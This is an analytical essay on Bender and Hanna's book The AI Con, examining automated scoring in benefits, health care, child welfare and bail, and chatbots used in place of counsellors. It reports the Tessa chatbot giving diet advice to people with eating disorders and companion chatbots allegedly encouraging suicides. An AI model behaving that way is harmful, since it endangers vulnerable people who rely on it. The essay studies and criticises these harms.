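# "The AI Con" by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna on AI in social services, medicine and law

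## The book and its argument about automated services

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is about the selling of artificial intelligence. Bender is a professor at the University of Washington and co-wrote the paper that nicknamed large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "stochastic parrots". Hanna worked on Google's Ethical AI team and is now director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They argue that companies oversell automated systems, which they call "AI hype", that people and institutions then rely on those systems for things they cannot do, and that people get hurt as a result.

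The book grew out of a podcast. In 2022 Bender found an online essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, an estimated sixty-minute read, which she thought too long to rebut on social media. So she and Hanna critiqued it live on the streaming platform Twitch, borrowing the format of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the streams began in August 2022 and became a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, in spring 2023. The book's cases go no later than 2024. Its preface is dated late 2024, and the host of KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a radio interview with Bender and Hanna, says they finished writing that September.

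Chapter 4, "If It Quacks Like a Doc: AI Hype and Social Services" (pages 67–100), uses "social services" broadly. The summary on the website Co-liberative Computing lists mental health, health care, law, welfare, housing, criminal justice and education. In education, according to the summary, Bender and Hanna expect privileged students to keep attentive human teachers while most others get software in overfull classes.

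### "AI" as a marketing term

Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that sellers use the term when they will profit from people believing their product is like a human being. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody markets them as AI. Bender and Hanna prefer the word "automation" because it makes people ask what exactly a machine is doing in place of a person. They sort products sold as AI into five types.

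| Type of automation | What the software does | Examples in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Makes or recommends consequential decisions about people | Setting bail, approving loans, screening résumés, allocating social benefits |
| Classification | Sorts inputs into categories | Organising photos, matching a security image to driver's license photos, targeting advertisements |
| Recommendation | Picks what to show someone from their history, or from that of similar people | Social media feeds, Amazon products, Netflix films |
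| Transcription and translation | Converts information from one format to another | Speech to text, reading license plates, machine translation |
| Text and image generation | Produces text or images in response to a written request | ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E |

The book's argument about services focuses mostly on automated decision making and text generation. Automated decision systems score or rank people, and officials, judges or insurers use the results to decide what those people receive or how to treat them. Text generators write answers to patients, clients or claimants. Bender and Hanna call a text generator a "synthetic text extruding machine", and Bender says she chose "extrude" because it is a little gross.

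Bender and Hanna argue that putting all five types under one label makes people more willing to accept software that decides who gets benefits or who counts as a likely repeat offender. If the tool that sharpens a photograph and the chatbot that will answer any question are supposedly the same thing, each seems cleverer than it would alone. In *The A.I. Con*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast Because Language, Bender says that a manager who has heard of one new thing that can do everything skips the ordinary work of procurement, which is to settle what the organisation needs, see which vendors offer it and check how each product performs at that job.

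### ELIZA and the imagined mind

Text generators play an outsized part in this because of how people understand language. In *Beyond the Hype*, a short summary of their book, Bender and Hanna write that we reflexively use everything we know or guess about a speaker, and whatever we share with them, to work out what they mean. A longer passage from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, supports this with research on infants. Babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone. They need a caregiver who is attending to the same thing as they are, with each aware of the other's attention, and they work out what words refer to by guessing what the caregiver means.

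A language model has had no caregiver to learn language from. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict which pieces of words are likely to follow which others, and it produces answers by repeating that prediction. Bender and Hanna infer that it has no access to meaning and no intention to communicate. But its output looks like something a person might have written, so readers imagine a mind behind it, as they do with any text.

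Bender and Hanna's historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly turns the client's own statements into questions. Weizenbaum did not think the program would be useful as therapy. He chose the format because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which a partner can get by without knowing anything about the world. He was alarmed by how quickly people credited the program with agency, and he criticized the field for the rest of his life. Kevin Crane's review of the book for the British socialist site Counterfire, also titled *The AI Con*, adds that Weizenbaum strongly opposed handing consequential decisions to any automated system. His work therefore already included both concerns of chapter 4, about machines that talk and machines that make decisions.

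In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, the physicist Suvrat Raju (2025) raises a serious objection to the claim that nothing in a language model amounts to understanding. He argues that memorised text cannot explain a model's sensible answers to long and novel questions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, allows 100,000⁶ (10³⁰) possible sequences of six tokens, far more than all the sentences anyone has ever written. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, then probed its internal workings and found that it had formed a representation of the game.

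Raju's argument is stronger, at least against the idea that the machine only pastes together scraps of its training text. The observation about readers still holds, though. People thought ELIZA understood them when it did not, so feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding. Bender and Hanna's case also does not rest entirely on linguistics. In *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* (2026), an episode on medicine from their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender says the trouble with a chatbot's answers is less that they are unreliable than that nobody is accountable for them, an objection that would apply even to a much better chatbot.

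### The argument about services

Bender and Hanna do not lay out their argument in numbered steps, so the order below is a reconstruction from their first chapter, passages of the fourth and their own summary.

1. Social services are short of money and staff, so many people cannot get a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer.
2. Automated systems produce something that resembles what those professionals produce.
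3. The tests that vendors cite do not measure the service itself.
4. Institutions adopt the systems to save money.
5. People who can pay keep human professionals.
6. Everyone else gets the automated version and bears the cost of its errors.

The argument starts from a point on which the book and the industry agree, that social services have gaps. AI sellers point to the "threadbare spots in social services" and offer to fill them with medical care, therapy and legal help for people who cannot afford any. Hanna agrees on the podcast that American health care needs transforming, but she denies that chatbots will transform it.

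In the second step, Bender and Hanna call the imitation a "facsimile". Lawyers and therapists deliver much of their work in words, so a machine that produces fluent words can seem to deliver the same thing. Bender and Hanna answer that the value lies in the thinking behind the words and in the relationship between the people. A score doesn't sound like a caseworker, but it appeals to an agency because it looks objective.

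Bender and Hanna illustrate the third step with Med-PaLM, Google's language model for medicine. Greg Corrado, Google's head of Health AI, boasted of its performance on a medical licensing exam and also said he would not want it used in his own family's care. Bender and Hanna deny that it passed the exam, but their main point is that multiple-choice questions about medicine are a poor guide to building something useful in a clinic. Hanna has since added that evaluations of health chatbots rely on a narrow set of benchmarks, typically the vendors' own. A system that produces scores may also predict a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure, instead of the one that matters. One hospital tool, for example, estimated patients' future spending instead of their need for care.

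Jerry Lawson (2025) supports the fourth step in *Book Review*, a largely hostile review for the legal research site LLRX. Lawson counts among the book's strengths its warning that the availability of AI will tempt governments and charities to underfund social services.

The fifth is the weakest. Bender and Hanna write that those in power will be sure to get services from actual people. Corrado's remark about his family is a telling anecdote, but the claim is mostly a forecast. Lawson calls their classroom version reasonable speculation, and complains that they support it with little more than an appeal to the history of educational technology.

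The sixth step is that bad systems can last because an error costs an institution money only if somebody contests it, and sick, old or poor people often do not. The book describes a lawsuit over software used to end nursing home stays early, in which the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth counted on patients not to contest errors. Such an arrangement, in which the institution keeps the savings and the people it serves bear the consequences of the mistakes, is called risk shifting.

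Much depends on what one compares the machine with. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in a January 2026 newspaper essay that medical AI need only be better than what patients have now, and that millions of people get counselling from chatbots because they cannot find or afford a human therapist. Bender replied on the podcast that this is not counselling, which does little to answer someone who has no therapist at all. The fourth step of the argument offers a better reply. If an agency treats the chatbot as a reason not to hire therapists, then comparing the chatbot with no care is no longer right, because the chatbot is part of the reason no other care is available. Whether agencies do this is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between services.

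### Effect and purpose

Those six steps all concern effects. In their summary, Bender and Hanna also make a claim about intent, writing that the "purpose of the AI con is to disconnect people from social services." That claim needs a different kind of evidence. A hospital that buys a flawed tool in good faith fits their account of the effects but counts against their claim about intent.

Bender and Hanna's other statements fit the weaker claim better. In chapter 1 they describe the con as a way to line someone's pockets, which makes profit the aim and the loss of services a consequence. They also allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. When Hendrix asked about automation in the US federal government, Bender said she had expected officials to present it as fairer and more objective, and at least to seem to care about providing services. She was surprised that people at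 DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, were in her view deliberately trying not to provide them. Her surprise makes sense only if deliberate withdrawal is the exception. In the same conversation, Hanna called the enthusiasm for such tools in California's state government an "own goal", which implies that the harm is unintended.

The stronger claim may therefore be true of particular officials whose intentions are on record. But it goes further than what Bender and Hanna say about the people involved if it is applied to the whole trade in automated services.

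### Accepted uses, and Lawson's objection

Bender and Hanna accept machine learning when the task is well defined, the system is properly tested and the training data is suitable. Their examples include spell-checkers and image processing that helps radiologists see which parts of a scan need the closest look. Elsewhere Bender also accepts automatic transcription, and machine translation if its makers are open about its accuracy. She would allow a language model inside a search engine for medical articles if the results were presented as possibly relevant articles rather than as an answer to the question. In most of these cases, a person who can judge the output is able to catch errors before they cause harm. Bender told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT.

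Lawson says Bender and Hanna think AI is always worthless. These examples show that they don't, though he is right that they grant no merit to generative systems. His more interesting criticism is that they conflate "legacy" AI, such as credit scoring and facial recognition, with newer applications built on language models. He says readers without technical knowledge will come away thinking the two have the same faults.

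The five types show that the charge misdescribes what Bender and Hanna believe. The book lists decision making and text generation separately, and one of its main complaints is that sellers blur them. Lawson's own distinction is also imprecise. He puts neural networks on the modern side, but modern facial recognition uses them too.

The charge is right about parts of the argument. People trust a chatbot because they imagine a mind behind it, but this does not explain why a hospital trusts a score. Yet Bender and Hanna's summary lists wise decisions about government services among the things that machines seem able to offer because they mimic language. The glamour of chatbots also cannot explain the hospital tool that predicted spending, because researchers published their study of it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed. The similarities between the two kinds of system are commercial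 and institutional: both involve inflated claims, a buyer looking for savings, and errors that affect people with little power to object.

Evidence about one kind of system therefore does not transfer to the other. For example, bias in a bail score is not evidence of how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and progress in chatbots does not fix the score. Raju agrees that systems that are claimed to predict social behaviour deserve the name "AI con", but refuses to apply it to language models.

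## Scores that decide on benefits, health care and bail

Automated decision systems usually work from records collected for another purpose, such as paying medical bills or collecting taxes. To build a predictive system, developers take past cases, choose an outcome that appears in the records, and fit a formula that predicts it from the other information. The formula then scores new people. Simpler systems instead apply a fixed rule, such as flagging anyone whose entries in two databases disagree.

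The institution using a score decides what it will trigger. It may set a cutoff above which a patient gets extra care or a family is investigated. It may have an employee review the case first, although that helps only if the employee has the time, information and freedom to disagree. The person concerned may be able to appeal, provided they know the score exists. These arrangements differ a good deal, as five American systems show.

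| System | Records it uses | What it estimates or flags | What follows | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care management score | A year of insurance claims | Next year's medical spending | The highest scorers get extra care | Many patients do not know they have a score |
| nH Predict (UnitedHealth) | Diagnosis, age, physical function, living situation | Days of nursing care needed | In dispute: a guide for staff, or the basis for ending payment | Appeal to the insurer, then to outside reviewers |
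| MiDAS (Michigan) | Earnings reported by claimants and employers | Suspected unemployment fraud | Repayment demands and penalties | Appeal, if the claimant sees the notice in time |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Pennsylvania) | County records on everyone named in a report | Likelihood of foster care | Staff decide whether to investigate | Families cannot see their scores |
| Quick Disability Determination (Social Security) | Disability applications | Claims that will probably succeed | Faster human review | The score alone denies nobody |

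Bender and Hanna describe the hospital score and nH Predict in their book. Raju notes that they also criticize algorithms used to advise judges on bail and to pick out children at risk. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025) mentions case studies on policing and housing. The details of the Michigan, Allegheny and Social Security systems come from other sources.

### A hospital score that predicted spending

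Hospitals run care management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They could see its inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which is more access than outsiders usually get. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

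The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs each year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poor transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination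 by doctors. Predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because accurate predictions would reproduce the gap.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. Black patients then made up 46.5 percent of those automatically put forward for the program, up from 17.7 percent. The simulation assumes that the hospital knows exactly how sick everyone is. The researchers also used the hospital's own data to train one model to predict costs and another, in the same way, to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black under the first model and 26.7 percent Black under the second. This smaller change is the better guide to what a hospital could achieve by replacing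 the proxy.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

Bender and Hanna describe the mechanism correctly but overstate the scale. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, they write that hospitals and insurers had applied this algorithm to about 200 million people. The paper gives that figure as an industry estimate for all tools of this kind. The case also supports their argument about proxies better than their argument about hype, since the vendor could truthfully have advertised the score's accuracy. Predicting cost also made some sense, because saving money was one of the program's aims. The patients ranked highest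 by the illness model accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, while those ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent. A hospital that switches to the illness model may therefore lose some potential savings.

### nH Predict and the 90 percent figure

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after a stay in hospital, by comparing the patient with similar past patients. In a class action filed in November 2023, the estates of two dead patients allege that UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, relied on these estimates to stop paying for care too early. They say the company knew that the system had an error rate of 90 percent. The families, as Bender and Hanna report, spent tens of thousands of dollars on care that the insurer did not cover.

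UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says the tool only helps staff tell patients and families what care they may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the software had displaced doctors' judgment or how often its estimates were wrong.

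The health news site STAT investigated how the company's staff used the tool. According to Bender and Hanna's summary of its reporting, UnitedHealth tried to get elderly patients out of nursing homes as fast as possible, even against their doctors' advice. When patients challenged a denial, case managers advised the reviewing doctors not to extend the stay by more than 1 percent, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Case managers who strayed from the targets lost their jobs. The executive in charge asked on a company podcast, "how do we get them out as soon as possible?" If this account is right, people reviewed the denials but could change almost nothing. Bender and Hanna write that STAT largely confirms the lawsuit. That is fair regarding the pressure on staff, but the reporting they describe does not establish the 90 percent figure.

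The complaint bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that reviewers reverse, and also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The other 9,980 denials could still be mostly wrong or mostly right.

| | Most denials correct | Most denials wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| All denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
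| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong denials reversed on appeal | 18 | 18 |
| Correct denials upheld on appeal | 2 | 2 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate across all denials | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 982 | 8,982 |

In the first situation, patients with a strong case are much more likely to appeal than patients with a weak one, which is plausible. In the second, both groups appeal at the same rate. Appeals alone are not enough to determine which situation is real, so independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of all denials. Comparing the estimates with how long patients actually stayed would not help much, because many patients leave when the insurer stops paying, which makes the estimate look correct.

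The rarity of appeals still supports the argument about risk shifting. In both columns, the insurer pays for 18 patients after losing on appeal and keeps the savings from more than 98 percent of its wrong denials. It therefore has an incentive to leave errors alone whether the true error rate is 10 or 90 percent. An article from The Conversation points out that appeals can take years, and this delay adds to the incentive. Whether UnitedHealth deliberately counted on this is a separate question.

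### Benefits and false debts

Some of the worst failures in public benefits involved very simple software. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 to compare what claimants and employers had reported. When the records disagreed, the system sent questions to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system recorded fraud.

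The agency then demanded the money back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. The agency also seized tax refunds and garnished wages. *Robogovt* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) reports that 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy after false accusations, and that the damage to their credit ratings lasted seven years and made it hard to get jobs or rent homes. *Technology and Public Law* records that two people attempted suicide.

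When the agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made automatically, it reversed about 93 percent of them. This is much better evidence than the figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, because the review was not limited to people who had appealed. In a 2017 settlement the agency agreed to stop using MiDAS's automated functions without human review and to refund some of the money.

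Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, when benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so to owe the state money. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes an official finding that no human meaningfully took part in calculating the debts or notifying people of them. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used a flawed algorithm to accuse people of benefit fraud for more than six years, with nobody in a position to override it. Normal Tech's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* recounts that the prime minister and the whole cabinet eventually resigned over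 the affair.

Matching two databases or dividing a year's income by 26 doesn't take advanced technology. Bender and Hanna suspect that some products sold as AI are a "fancy wrapper around some spreadsheets". The greater problem in Michigan and Australia was that officials treated the computer's output as a debt unless the citizen could disprove it. The legal scholar Michele Gilman writes that before the pandemic most supposed welfare fraud came from honest mistakes or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. A system that treats every discrepancy as fraud will therefore accuse many people who made a mistake.

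A decision can be hard to challenge even when people know that software was involved. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes how Idaho and Arkansas used algorithms to set the hours of home care that disabled people on Medicaid received. The algorithms cut those hours drastically, and the states did not explain why. Idaho at first refused to release details, calling its software a trade secret. Courts ruled both programs illegal, but the plaintiffs still had little idea how the systems had reached their results. Nevada is developing a tool that would use a generative model to transcribe appeal hearings in a backlog of 40,000 unemployment cases and recommend a decision for an employee to approve or override. Legal experts warn that employees may feel pressure to decide quickly. If an employee hastily approves a wrong recommendation, it is unclear whether anyone could legally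 overturn the decision.

### Automation and austerity

Bender and Hanna argue that AI systems serve people who want to cut money from social services and justify austerity. When Hendrix asked about DOGE in 2025, Bender said she wasn't sure why it bothered to automate, since its goal seemed to be to destroy the whole system. She guessed that Musk might just be fascinated by AI. Hanna compared the tools to a flawed paper by two Harvard economists that politicians had used to justify spending cuts. She said the paper was at least research, whereas there is very little evidence that automating social services saves time.

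Indiana's experience supports the claim that automation replaces people. The state moved applications for food aid and Medicaid from career caseworkers to online forms and a call center. Scientific American reports a million denials in three years, an increase of 54 percent. The Roosevelt Institute finds that governments have been cutting staff before the software can do their work. It also finds that federal agencies announced "AI-first" strategies after a hiring freeze and the departure of 23,000 workers.

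But some governments turn to software because they cannot fill jobs. In Hawaii, one in four public sector posts were vacant, and Idaho's head of human resources said she was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people. Automation could still make these shortages permanent if legislators take the software as a reason not to raise pay, but that would be neglect rather than the deliberate withdrawal that Bender sees in DOGE.

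### Child welfare and bail

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool combines hundreds of data elements about each person in a report into one score, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* explains that the tool applies only to less serious allegations, because the county must investigate abuse and severe neglect in any case.

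The tool predicts a child's risk of entering foster care within two years, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Foster care is a proxy for harm, just as spending was a proxy in the hospital case. Officials and judges decide on placements, and their decisions may reflect which families they watch most closely as well as which children come to harm. In 2016, African American children made up 38 percent of the county's foster children but less than 19 percent of its young people. This gap does not prove that the decisions were biased, but a model trained on them cannot separate bias from need.

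The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) investigated the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union. The two groups were concerned that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, and the US Department of Justice shared that concern (HRDAG, 2023). Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, says in an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center that many people do not know the county uses the tool. She thinks families should have the right to everything in their file.

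Bail scores estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if the judge releases them. The scores use arrest as a proxy for crime, but arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that adding information can make such a score worse. For example, a defendant's neighborhood may have little to do with whether they commit a crime but a lot to do with whether the police arrest them. Including it then makes the score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

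Even if crime records were perfect, people could still disagree about whether a risk score is fair. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it found, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. The score's maker replied that a high score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Data, Responsibly's *Fairness Reader* (2024), a course reader, collects ProPublica's article and the mathematical papers that followed, which explain how both claims could be true.

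Suppose the police will rearrest 50 of every 100 people in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags will be rearrested.

- In group A it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. Those 20 are 40 percent of the 50 people whom the police would not have rearrested.
- In group B it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly. Those 8 are 10 percent of the 80 people whom the police would not have rearrested.

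A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet harmless people in group A are four times as likely to get one. No formula can make the reliability of a flag and the rates of both kinds of error equal across the groups, unless the groups have the same rate of rearrest or the score predicts perfectly. Whoever adopts a bail score has to make a political choice about which of these matters most.

### Scores and human judgment

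Defenders of scores reply that judges, doctors and social workers have biases too, and that those are harder to check. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, argues that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information. A score treats identical records identically. An auditor can run it on thousands of cases, change one input and see how the score changes, which nobody can do with a judge. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls for developers to audit their products before using them on patients, and says that medicine needs AI to handle the number of variables involved.

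His study partly supports this. Doctors saw the hospital scores along with other information about their patients, and 19.2 percent of the patients who ended up in the program were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, so the doctors raised the share only slightly. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2 percent. Replacing the proxy would therefore have raised the share far more than having doctors review the original score, though the study did not test how doctors would have chosen without a score.

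In Allegheny County, human review seems to have helped more. The Associated Press reported that social workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that the tool on its own would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of the other children. The gap was smaller in the workers' actual decisions. County officials called the calculation hypothetical because they never let the tool decide alone.

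Audits are also getting easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased target for a health score using data on 1,024 patients, 3 percent of what was available. But auditors still need the records. Obermeyer's team had a hospital willing to share them, while the plaintiffs in Idaho had to go to court. The argument that scores are the more accountable option therefore holds only where institutions give outsiders access to their records.

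How an institution uses a score also matters. For more than a decade, the Social Security Administration has used a model to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed and send them for faster human review. A mistake can keep an applicant out of the fast queue, but the model does not reject anyone. Experts cited by the Roosevelt Institute count this among the most successful uses of automation in government. However, the model favors people with common conditions, and applicants with more complex diagnoses, such as mental illness, still depend on the agency having enough staff.

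## Chatbots as counsellors, doctors and lawyers

Unlike a scoring system, which leaves someone else to provide the service, a chatbot takes over the conversation, which is most of therapy and a large part of medicine and law.

### The eating disorders helpline

For more than 20 years the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, ran a helpline by phone and online chat. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Five or six employees supervised up to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders, according to NPR's reporting in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. During the pandemic, contacts more than doubled, and many callers were suicidal. Abbie Harper, one of the employees, writes in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that the staff asked for adequate staffing and training, and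 organized a union when NEDA made no meaningful changes.

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) gives most of the dates that follow. The account of the software change comes from a second NPR report, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Michigan Public, 2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, opens on NEDA's website alongside the helpline |
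| Later in 2022 | Cass, the company that runs Tessa, adds a feature that generates new answers |
| March 17, 2023 | Helpline employees vote to unionize |
| March 27, 2023 | Federal officials certify the union |
| March 31, 2023 | NEDA tells the employees that it will close the helpline and move to Tessa around June 1 |
| May 29, 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had an eating disorder for years, publicizes weight-loss advice she got from Tessa |
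| May 30, 2023 | NEDA takes Tessa down |

Bender and Hanna get the outline right but not all of the details. They write that NEDA fired its workers and soon afterwards brought a poorly tested chatbot online, but the chatbot, Tessa, had already been online for a year. They also state as a fact that the dismissals broke US labor law, but neither of the two case files at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) contains a ruling. The union election vote was 4–0, according to the NLRB's election record, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). The union then accused NEDA of unlawful dismissal, but the case file, the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), ends on May 31 with the board approving a request to withdraw the charge. An individual's separate charge, also listed as the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), ended the same way on the same day.

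NEDA's leaders denied that they closed the helpline because of the union. They said that volunteers had no crisis training, that reporting duties had increased the organization's legal risk, and that people could wait 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. The timing makes the workers' suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. NEDA's chief executive later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate. That is hard to reconcile with NPR's recording of the March 31 call, in which the board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa".

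The case's relevance to language models depends on how Tessa produced the advice. Reddy and Reddy call it a scripted program, but the people who built and ran it give a different account. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who led the original team, told NPR that her group wrote every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said his company had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a systems upgrade. WMAR's *chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful* reports that Fitzsimmons-Craft later read Maxwell's conversation and concluded that the diet advice was AI-generated and had never been part of her program. A language model therefore very likely generated it.

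The scripted version also had problems. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that Tessa often could not respond properly to replies the team had not foreseen. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user answered that they would not eat, and the scripted reply congratulated them. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even this version was not truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge the tone of users' comments. But the AI only selected among replies that people had written, so this version could not compose a diet plan, although it could miss a danger sign.

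The researchers had tested the scripted Tessa in a randomized trial, and it reduced worries about weight and shape among the women who used it. "Poorly tested" is therefore accurate for the upgraded program but unfair to the original. NEDA says nobody told it about the upgrade, while Rauws says the contract covered it. In late May 2023, NPR was still quoting Fitzsimmons-Craft as saying that Tessa could not go off the rails. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender has since raised the more general concern that a vendor may change a closed commercial product after a hospital has evaluated and approved it.

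NEDA was also about to use Tessa for people the researchers hadn't tested it on. Chan and colleagues excluded anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them details of other help, including NEDA's helpline. A year later, NEDA planned to close that helpline and leave Tessa in its place.

This makes the case good evidence that an institution may use a chatbot as a reason to end a human service, but weaker evidence of how many people were harmed. Bender and Hanna write that Tessa gave its advice to people calling the hotline, but the exchanges that became public came from Maxwell, who was trying it out, and from a psychologist, Alexis Conason, who reproduced them. Bender and Hanna discussed both women's posts a few days later in *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023), and Bender already suspected that someone had added a language model.

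### Therapy chatbots

The book names Woebot, Wysa and Pyx Health, which, according to a passage on Goodreads, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to develop mental health chatbots. In Woebot's first trial, depression fell more among college students who used it for two weeks than among those who only received information. The difference was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations, and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers this trial and 13 other studies, all of which found short-term improvements in depression. The results for anxiety were mixed.

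Bender and Hanna also report the death of a Belgian man known as Pierre, who killed himself after talking for six weeks to a companion chatbot on an app called Chai, which was not a therapy product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of heavy ChatGPT use. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that its newer model gave 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies. Muldowney and Bender (2025) object in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?* that this means little without knowing how many there were to begin with.

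Individual deaths cannot show how often chatbots cause or prevent harm. The best trial so far tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on material based on established methods of psychotherapy. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that the researchers enrolled 210 people who had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or who were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and gave the other 104 no access. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average.

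That figure compares users with themselves before the trial, and the control group improved too. In the *NEJM AI* results, depression scores after eight weeks had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among people with access to Therabot and by 4.2 points among those without. The 3.7-point difference is a real benefit, but about half of the users' improvement would probably have happened anyway.

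The people in the control group also knew that they were getting no treatment, so some of the difference between the groups may come from attention and hope. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment. It also notes that the participants at risk of an eating disorder had not yet developed one, which was also true in Tessa's trial. Participants trusted Therabot about as much as a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). People trusted ELIZA too, so the fall in participants' symptoms is much better evidence that Therabot helped than their trust is.

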